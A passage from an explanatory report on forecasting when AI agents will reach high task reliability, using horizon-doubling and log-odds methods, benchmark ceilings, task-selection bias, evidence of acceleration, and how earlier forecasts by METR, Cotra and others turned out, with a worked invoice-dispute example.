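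A fast-growing 50% horizon doesn't guarantee 95% reliability soon. On OpenAI's research tasks, the 50% horizon doubled in about five months and the 80% horizon in about 19, by a rough calculation from OpenAI's March and October rates. The fitted curve for October gives a 95% horizon of only a minute and a half. If that horizon doubles every five months, agents will reach 95% success on tasks of about three hours in 34 months, compared with 21 months by the log-odds method. If it doubles every 19 months, they will take more than ten years. The ten-year figure extends a very uncertain slope a long way, so nobody should plan around it.

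Princeton's reliability scores, which rose only slightly across 24 months of models, also suggest caution, although those scores leave little room for large gains.

### Errors that better models don't remove

A success rate can stop rising before it reaches the required level because a more capable model can't fix every cause of failure. Some suppliers' emails are too vague for anyone to interpret, some delivery records are missing, and some entries in the answer key are wrong.

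If 3% of OpenAI's shorter tasks were impossible, the success rate could never exceed 97%. Fitting the line with that ceiling raises the estimated wait for a 95% success rate from 21 months to 26, and the rate would never reach 99%. With a ceiling of 96%, the wait for 95% is about 30 months. The ceiling has almost no effect on success rates around 46%, so we can't tell from the results so far whether it exists.

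Agents can also have persistent weaknesses that other models don't share. For example, GPT-6 Astra never solved some Thinkingbox-Bench tasks that other models did solve. Such a weakness may disappear in a later model, but there is no particular reason to expect it to disappear by a predicted date.

The invoice company can check whether agents' accuracy has a ceiling by reading the disputes that two successive agents both got wrong. If the October agent got 54 disputes wrong and a senior clerk finds that 12 of them have no clear right answer, about 2% of the stored disputes are beyond any agent. The company should then fix those records or send such disputes to people, and estimate when an agent will be able to handle the rest.

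### Changes in the choice of tasks

METR says it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within one or two years. It tries to keep them equally fair to people and models, but acknowledges a possible selection bias. If designers are good at guessing which tasks will soon become possible, progress on a benchmark will be faster than progress on work that nobody picked with AI in mind, such as the invoice company's disputes.

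Changes in what OpenAI's researchers delegate could also distort the forecast. Suppose they had moved to easier work by October, and the October agents would have succeeded on only 40% of the tasks delegated in March, instead of the reported 46%. The wait for 95% would then be 29 months instead of 21. If they had moved to harder work and the comparable October figure were 52%, the wait would be 16 months. Testing on stored disputes avoids this problem, as long as the developers don't tune the agent to them.

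### Whether progress is speeding up

A constant doubling time is itself an assumption. If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take:

D × (r^n − 1)/(r − 1)

For the invoice case with g = 10 and a first doubling that takes four months, the wait is 23.5 months if every doubling takes the same time. The wait is 18.5 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, or 30 months if each takes 10% more.

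The best evidence for acceleration is METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR also cautions that the index behind the estimate covers easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this.

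Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

The speed-up also depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. A company can buy only public models, so the doubling time for those models is the relevant one. Dividing a four-month doubling time from 2026 by 1.9 would also be a mistake, because the four months already include some of the acceleration.

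Growth could also slow down. Developers expanded reinforcement learning quickly from a small base, and they can't keep multiplying it once it takes up a large share of their computing. Naam's figures from OpenAI already show slower growth at 80% success in real work than benchmark trends had implied. These uncertainties matter little for a wait of less than a year, which involves only two or three doublings, but they are a good reason to widen the range in both directions for longer waits.

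### How earlier forecasts turned out

The AI 2027 scenario included a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon comes sooner than the last. A commenter in tdo's discussion read it as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, and doubted that any model would get there, since GPT-5 had managed only 25 minutes. Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes late that year. Mythos Preview reached four hours in the first half of 2026, so the forecast was about nine times too high for the end of 2025 but only about half a year early.

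Cotra's forecast for 2026 was too low. On 14 January she expected the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks to be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Three weeks later Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. It solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest tasks at least once, but only four reliably. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

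If the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra is a 50% horizon, it is at the top of her original range and well below the new guess. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months after Astra's release in September, they would reach about 85 hours by the end of December.

Cotra also argues that very long projects are easier to divide into parts than tasks of a few hours, so an agent that can handle 80 hours of work might be able to handle projects of almost any size. This is a reason to expect horizons to grow faster than before, but not to expect fewer mistakes in a half-hour dispute, which is too short to benefit from being divided.

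People have also underestimated how much AI would speed up research. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, compared with METR's estimate of nearly 2 times for Anthropic. Since METR's report, some forecasters have moved their predicted dates much earlier. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, as now expecting 2027 to bring an "intelligence explosion", meaning very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself. The magazine adds that even most people who worry about such extreme risks think they are a few years away.

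The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey asked a question closer to the one a company has to answer. Respondents estimated when AI would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person eight hours. Experts expected this in 2030, superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) in 2028, and the public in 2037.

The methods in this section produce almost as wide a spread. On METR's tasks, Mythos Preview's four-hour horizon was one doubling short of eight hours, and that doubling would have taken until about autumn 2026. On OpenAI's research tasks, the 80% horizon of 16 minutes is nearly five doublings short, which would take until mid-2028 at four months per doubling or until 2034 at 19 months. The superforecasters' date is therefore consistent with horizons on real work growing about as fast as they do on benchmarks, while the experts' date allows for slower growth. Much of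 the disagreement could come from people having different tasks in mind.

### Reporting an estimate

An estimate should name the task, the success rate, whether anyone reviews the work, and a range of dates. The invoice company might write that it expects an agent will first be able to settle 95% of half-hour disputes correctly without review between January 2027 and September 2028, most likely around the middle of 2027. The company bases that range on its results on the same 601 disputes, which were 84% in February and 91% in October.

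The company should list its other assumptions beside the dates: a steady rise in log-odds, an unchanged mix of disputes and no ceiling below 95%. It should also give the horizon method's result, which is about three months from October with a four-month doubling time. Managers who see only one date may not realise that another, equally reasonable assumption would move it by half a year.

They should also agree in advance which result would change the estimate. For the best agent available in February 2027, the log-odds trend implies a success rate of about 93%, and a four-month doubling time implies about 96%. If the company tests that agent on 601 disputes, the margin of error will be about two points either way. A score near 96% would make the estimated date earlier and justify a full test of that agent on new disputes. If the score is still 91%, the company should stop assuming that a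 better model will solve the problem soon, read the failed cases, and decide whether to redesign the work or keep a reviewer.
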